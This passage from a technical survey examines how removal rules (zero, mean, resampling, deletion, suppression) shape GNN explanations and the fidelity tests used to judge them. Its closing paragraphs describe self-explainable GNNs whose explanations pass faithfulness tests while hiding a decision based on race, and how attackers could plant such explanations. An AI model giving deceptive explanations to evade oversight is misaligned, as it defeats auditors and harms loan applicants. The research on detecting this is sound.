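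Ablating connections can lower the score as well as raise it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a text-copying task. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when they kept only the connections in the circuit. The effect was the opposite for IOI, so no simple correction would make scores from the two kinds of test comparable.

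Miller and colleagues also argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation chosen. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew what every part did. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and makes the connection seem essential.

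Earlier researchers treated the zero-based circuit as correct and found that three circuit-discovery algorithms failed to recover it fully. Those algorithms used resampling or approximated it, and when Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms' results with the resample-based circuit, all three had recovered it perfectly. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted and the question is how the model chooses between the names.

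## Whether fidelity tests can settle the choice

When two removal rules produce different explanations, an obvious way to choose between them is to test the explanations. For graphs, researchers mostly use fidelity tests, which don't require anyone to know the correct explanation in advance. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) uses two scores, one for whether an explanation is necessary to the prediction and one for whether it is sufficient. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, G the whole graph and R the explanation:

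Fid+ = p(G) − p(G without R)

Fid− = p(G) − p(R alone)

Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability of 90% on the whole graph, 30% with the explanation removed and 80% on the explanation alone. Fid+, or deletion fidelity, is then 60 percentage points and Fid− is 10. A good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a low Fid−.

The two scores can disagree. If an applicant's high income and long credit history would each secure a loan, the model still approves it when only her income is kept, so income is sufficient. The model also approves it when only her income is removed, so income isn't necessary. Both scores are unreliable for a model that nearly always predicts the most common class, a problem that *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* encountered. Such a model usually keeps its prediction whatever the tester removes, so even a random explanation looks sufficient.

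The larger problem is that fidelity tests are circular, because the tester has to choose a removal rule, just as the explainer did. If an explainer ranks inputs by removing them one at a time, it puts first the input whose removal changes the output most. No other explainer's first choice can score higher on a test that uses the same rule. In the seven-node example, isolation ranks b first by size of effect and mean substitution ranks a first, so the top-ranked input depends on which rule the tester chooses.

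In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) repeat Hsieh and colleagues' related criticism that a test which sets inputs to a baseline favours inputs far from that baseline. If a mean-based explanation gives an average income no credit, a mean-based test will support that result, because replacing an average income with the mean changes nothing.

### Deleting an edge or suppressing its message

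Di Mauro and colleagues studied the circularity for edges, where the choice is between deleting an edge and suppressing its message. They prove that the two methods always give the same output if every layer of the GNN meets two conditions and the final prediction depends only on the nodes' final representations:

1. Adding a message of zero never changes the aggregate.
2. The weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges are present.

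If the node that receives the messages 2, 4 and 9 sums them, deleting the edge that carries the 9 gives 6, and so does setting the 9 to zero. If it averages them, deleting the edge gives (2 + 4)/2 = 3, but setting the 9 to zero gives (2 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2, so the mean fails the first condition. Degree-normalised and attention aggregation fail the second condition, because removing one edge changes the weights of the others.

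The proof is by induction on the network's layers. Both methods start from the same node features, so the surviving messages in the first layer are the same. If the conditions hold, every node then computes the same representation under both methods, so the messages in the second layer also match, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

A network can fail both conditions and still give the same output under deletion and suppression, because the failures can cancel. Suppose it multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then averages. Deleting the 9 gives (4 + 8)/2 = 6, and suppressing it gives (6 + 12 + 0)/3 = 6. None of the networks that Di Mauro and colleagues tested works this way.

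They measured the gap between the methods on untrained networks, using every possible set of removed edges in a small graph. GIN is a GNN that adds up messages with equal weights, GraphSAGE can either add or average them, and GATv2 is the newer form of GAT. The last column gives the largest difference in any logit:

| Network | Zero messages change nothing | Weights independent of other edges | Largest gap |
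|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The figures show that failing either condition can separate the two methods. They don't show how large the gap is in a trained network.

In the first layer of a GCN, isolating a node and suppressing its message differ only in how they weight the remaining messages. On the small citation graph, isolating node a raised the weight of v's own message from 0.33 to 0.50 and the weight of b's message from 0.41 to 0.50. Suppressing a's message would leave both weights unchanged. The two methods therefore differ by 0.17 times v's own message plus 0.09 times b's. If those messages have opposite signs, the two terms partly cancel, so a large change in weights doesn't always mean a large change in output.

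### Testing each ranking under both rules

Di Mauro and colleagues then tested whether the removal rule used in the test determines which explanation scores better. They used nine datasets of whole graphs, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and network type, they trained 40 models, ten at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. They scored two Integrated Gradients rankings, one built by deletion and one by suppression, under both rules, using the total fall in the predicted class's logit.

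GIN served as a control, because the theory predicts no difference between the rules. The largest gap across nine GIN combinations was 0.000009, which is rounding error. The networks trained on the dataset Tox21 had learned little more than to predict the common class, so the researchers excluded them from the comparison. That left eight combinations with GCNs and three with GATv2. Four of them show the range of results:

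| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion ranking when the test deletes edges | Lead of the suppression ranking when the test suppresses messages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

If the test's rule had no effect, one ranking's lead would equal the other's deficit, and the two would sum to zero. The sum was clearly positive in ten of the 11 combinations. In nine, both leads were positive, meaning each ranking won the test that used its own rule. On Synth-Dist, where the GNN judges whether two planted houses are close together, the suppression ranking won both tests, but by far more when the test suppressed messages.

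BA-2Motifs was the exception. Its sum was slightly negative (95% confidence interval −0.561 to 0.064), and it fell from +0.43 with two network layers to −0.92 with four.

These results are strong evidence against using a single fidelity test to choose between deletion and suppression. In most cases, the choice of test would have decided the winner. But a ranking doesn't always win under its own rule. With GNNExplainer's masks, each ranking won under its own rule in only four combinations, and on BA-MultiShapes each did better under the other rule. This is hard to interpret because GNNExplainer is unstable. In a pilot, its rankings still hadn't settled after 1,600 rounds of optimisation, and the main test used 100.

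Di Mauro and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a simpler check. They took the rankings from GNNExplainer's standard mask, which suppresses messages, and scored each ranking under both rules. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, and in two of those seven the ranking did better when the test deleted edges. The choice of rule can therefore change an explanation's fidelity score, but not in a predictable direction.

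The results also depend on which output the test measures and what it removes as a unit. For GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the higher score when the researchers measured logits and the lower score when they measured probabilities. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, one for each message direction, and the main experiment ranked and removed these separately. When the researchers grouped each pair instead, both leads were positive in all 11 combinations, and the sum for BA-2Motifs rose from −0.263 to 0.332.

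The experiment covers only classifiers of whole graphs, and all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules. The researchers chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the results of this one. They don't claim that either rule is correct or that a larger fall means a better explanation. Deletion can produce impossible molecules, and suppression can produce internal calculations that never occurred in training. The researchers recommend reporting the removal rule, output, target class and unit with any fidelity score, and testing under both rules when the question doesn't determine which to use.

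They didn't test dataset means or random draws. The circularity should be at least as serious for those, since substituting the mean for a neighbour and disconnecting it can give opposite signs for its effect on the output.

### Retraining after removal

One way to make the test fairer is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. Hooker and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for image classifiers, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Amara and colleagues describe it, the tester removes the features that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much its performance falls. The retrained model has seen many images with missing parts, so a fall in performance is less likely to occur because the input is unfamiliar.

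GInX-Eval adapts the idea to graphs. It works like this:

1. Train a GNN and have an explainer rank the edges of every graph.
2. Remove the top 10% of the explanation's edges from every training and test graph.
3. Fine-tune the GNN on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score at each step is one minus the accuracy, so a higher score means that the removed edges carried more information. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the informative edges first:

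EdgeRank = Σ_t (1 − t) × ( GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If the whole fall happens when the first 10% of edges are removed, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If it happens only when the share removed rises from 80% to 90%, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Amara and colleagues first showed that ordinary fidelity can score wrong explanations above correct ones. They used six datasets, including molecules and graphs with planted shapes, and a keep-only score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Five of the datasets came with a known correct explanation, and on four of them it scored only about 0.5. The best score went to the exact inverse of the correct explanation on MNISTbin and to random edges on BA-2Motifs. Setting the weights of removed edges to zero, instead of deleting the edges, also changed the top three explainers on all but one dataset.

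They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs. In a set of toxic and non-toxic molecules, the GNN treated the fragments that explained why a molecule was toxic as more like non-toxic molecules. It therefore predicted "non-toxic", and the explanation got a poor score even though it had picked out a toxic fragment. Another possible cause is that the GNN didn't use the edges that people consider correct, and ordinary fidelity can't distinguish between the two causes.

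With fine-tuning, most explainers did no better than random in most cases. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and most explainers that train a second network to generate explanations beat the gradient-based methods and Occlusion. PGM-Explainer fills nodes with their mean features, while the test removes edges, so its success can't come from using the same removal rule as the test. Its success isn't evidence for using the mean either, since PGM-Explainer differs from the other explainers in much more than how it replaces inputs.

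The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. If the tester removes the dollar column that the bank's model relied on, the retrained model can use the euro column instead, and accuracy doesn't fall. An explanation that correctly ranked the dollar column first then gets the same score as one that picked a useless feature. Amara and colleagues acknowledge this problem for correlated edges, where accuracy may not change until the last of them is removed, and then drops suddenly.

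Retraining also lets the model learn from the gaps. In BA-2Motifs, one class contains a planted house with six edges and the other a ring with five. If an explainer finds these shapes perfectly and the tester deletes them, graphs of one class lose six edges and graphs of the other lose five. A retrained GNN might use that difference to identify the class, and the perfect explanation would then score badly. How the tester removes edges therefore still matters, and GInX-Eval requires a choice between deleting them and setting their weights to zero. Amara and colleagues prefer deletion because they found it more informative. They offer GInX-Eval as a check on explainers and datasets, not for routine use, because fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of computation.

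### Gentler removal and familiar masks

Two later methods, robust fidelity (2024) and F-Fidelity, try to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Di Mauro and colleagues describe them as randomising the test or fine-tuning the model for it. Removing a few edges of an explanation at random leaves a graph closer to the original than removing all of them. But removing only a few may miss the importance of edges that can substitute for each other, as with income and credit history when either alone would secure a loan.

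*F-Fidelity* (2024) tests fidelity scores by degrading an explainer step by step with random changes, which produces a series of explainers whose correct order is known. A good fidelity score should reproduce that order. The paper reports that F-Fidelity consistently did so better than existing scores on images, time series and text. It also shows that, if an explainer is faithful, its F-Fidelity scores can be used to infer how many inputs the correct explanation contains.

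This is good evidence that F-Fidelity distinguishes an explanation from a noisier copy of it, but not that it can be used to choose between mean substitution and isolation. All the degraded explainers come from one original and share its removal rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score is biased towards that rule. The known order of the explainers also depends on the original being reasonably good, because adding noise to a bad explanation may not make it worse.

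For text, a model can be trained on masked inputs before anyone tests an explanation, so that inputs with words removed resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. The tester then examines the model that developers would use, which avoids the main objection to retraining. However, the paper also searches for the explanation that scores best on the test. That is reasonable if the mask token is the right way to remove a word, but an explanation found this way can't be evidence that the mask token is the right choice.

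All these methods change the test but not the explanation. As Di Mauro and colleagues point out, explainers also perturb the model when they build an explanation, so making the test more robust deals with the choice of replacement in the test but not in the explainer.

### Planted shapes

A test that removes nothing avoids the circularity. Researchers can plant a shape in a graph, make the label depend on it and check whether the explainer finds it. Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX this way, taking as many top-ranked nodes as the shape contains and measuring accuracy. GraphSVX scored 0.99 on BA-Shapes, 0.93 on BA-Community, 0.97 on Tree-Cycles and 0.93 on Tree-Grid. It beat GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on these four datasets and on one of two datasets of whole graphs. The exception was a set of molecules, where the correct answer was a chemical group, which suited methods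 that score edges.

Tests on graphs with planted shapes can show that a removal rule misses something obvious. Filling removed nodes with the mean fails on BA-Shapes because all the nodes there have identical features, so that failure is weak evidence about how the rule would do on a citation network.

A planted shape may also be the wrong standard for judging an explanation, because the GNN may use only part of it. In BA-2Motifs, the house is the ring plus one edge, so a GNN could separate the classes by detecting that edge alone. An explainer that correctly reported this would lose points for leaving out the rest of the house.

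Sampling more coalitions doesn't always raise GraphSVX's accuracy on Tree-Cycles or BA-Shapes. On Tree-Cycles, accuracy was 0.83 with 500 samples, 0.95 with 1,500 and 0.88 with 3,000. The result of comparing two removal rules could therefore easily change with the number of samples.

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a way to score explanations without removing inputs or knowing the correct explanation. They train a new GNN with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs in size or some other property. The explanation's score is the percentage improvement over ordinary training. If accuracy on those graphs is 70% with ordinary training and 77% with the penalty, the score is 10%.

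The study trained 11,200 models. With the correct explanations and a graph attention network (GAT), every reported score was positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But the study tested each model on three groups of unfamiliar graphs and reported only the best result, which pushes the scores upwards. Many explainers scored exactly zero on graphs with planted triangles, but these zeros do not reflect the explainers' quality. The procedure reduces each explainer's output to one common pattern of at least three nodes, often just a path of three. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had no effect.

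The method can also give a poor score to an explanation that describes the model accurately. If a GNN relies on a misleading shortcut, an accurate explanation will identify that shortcut, and a new GNN trained to focus on it should do badly on unfamiliar graphs.

### Added noise

Cora and PubMed, a larger citation network, have no known correct explanations, so Duval and Malliaros looked for explanations that were clearly wrong. They added 20% more features to each dataset, filled them with random values and retrained the GNNs. Cora gained 287 random words, each with a 1.3% chance of appearing in a paper, and PubMed gained 100 features that were zero 90% of the time. The researchers then explained 50 predictions with each explainer and counted how many of the added features ranked near the top.

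GraphSVX included almost none of the added features, and generally fewer than GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, SHAP, LIME and a greedy method. Its filter, which discards features near their mean, doesn't explain this by itself. On Cora the added words are about as rare as the real ones, so the filter discards both at about the same rate, and about one in six words chosen at random from the rest would still be an added word.

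The result shows that setting features to their means doesn't cause GraphSVX to give much credit to random features. It doesn't show that the mean is better than the alternatives, because they should pass the same test. If a model ignores a feature, changing that feature never changes the output, so its exact score is zero under mean substitution, zero replacement and marginal sampling. Conditional sampling can credit an ignored feature, but only if the feature is related to others, and the features in this test were random. To separate marginal from conditional sampling, the researchers would have had to add copies of real features and decide whether a copy deserves credit.

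The test on added papers rests on a less secure assumption, that the network ignores them. Each added paper had a 0.3% chance of a link to each of Cora's 2,708 papers, which gives it about eight links, twice the average for a real paper. Duval and Malliaros found that the GAT's attention weights averaged 0.11 for added papers and 0.15 for real ones, so the GAT gave the added papers less weight but didn't ignore them. On PubMed, adding papers lowered a GCN's test accuracy from 88% to 77%, though the GAT's fell only from 85% to 83%. If a network does use an added paper, an explanation that includes the paper is correct, but the test counts that explanation as a mistake.

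### Scores that disagree or miss a false explanation

Even researchers who agree on how to remove inputs may disagree about which explanation is better. Di Mauro and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX for a GCN on the Mutagenicity dataset, deleting the same number of edges for each. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the prediction more often, by 7.24 percentage points. But the fall in the logit didn't clearly favour either explainer, and neither did any of the tests that kept only the selected edges.

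Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can score well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines two measures, sufficiency and necessity, by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, sufficiency of 0.9 and necessity of 0.1 give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. Both measures still depend on which changes to the graph are permitted, such as removing nodes or edges, and someone has to choose those changes.

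Keeping only the explanation causes another problem for self-explainable GNNs, which select part of the graph as an explanation and base their prediction on it. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran such networks on their own explanations and often got different explanations, because masking some edges had changed the messages used to compute the scores of the others. The edges that mattered mostly kept their scores, so Tai and colleagues suggest improving the explanation by lowering the scores of edges whose scores change.

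A more serious failure is an explanation that passes the test but has nothing to do with how the network decides. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that many self-explainable GNNs can predict as accurately as possible while producing such explanations. For example, the first part of a network might use the whole graph to decide whether to refuse a loan, then highlight one harmless node for "refuse" and a different one for "approve". The second part reads the decision from the highlighted node. If a tester gives the second part only that node, the prediction stays the same, so the explanation looks sufficient even if the first part based its decision on race.

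Azzolin and colleagues found that most faithfulness measures can miss such false explanations. An attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, much as a dishonest developer can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP. These explanations can also arise in ordinary training. The researchers' new measure reliably identified them in both situations. Using it would rule out some very bad explanations, but two removal rules can both give explanations that reflect how the model works and still produce different scores.
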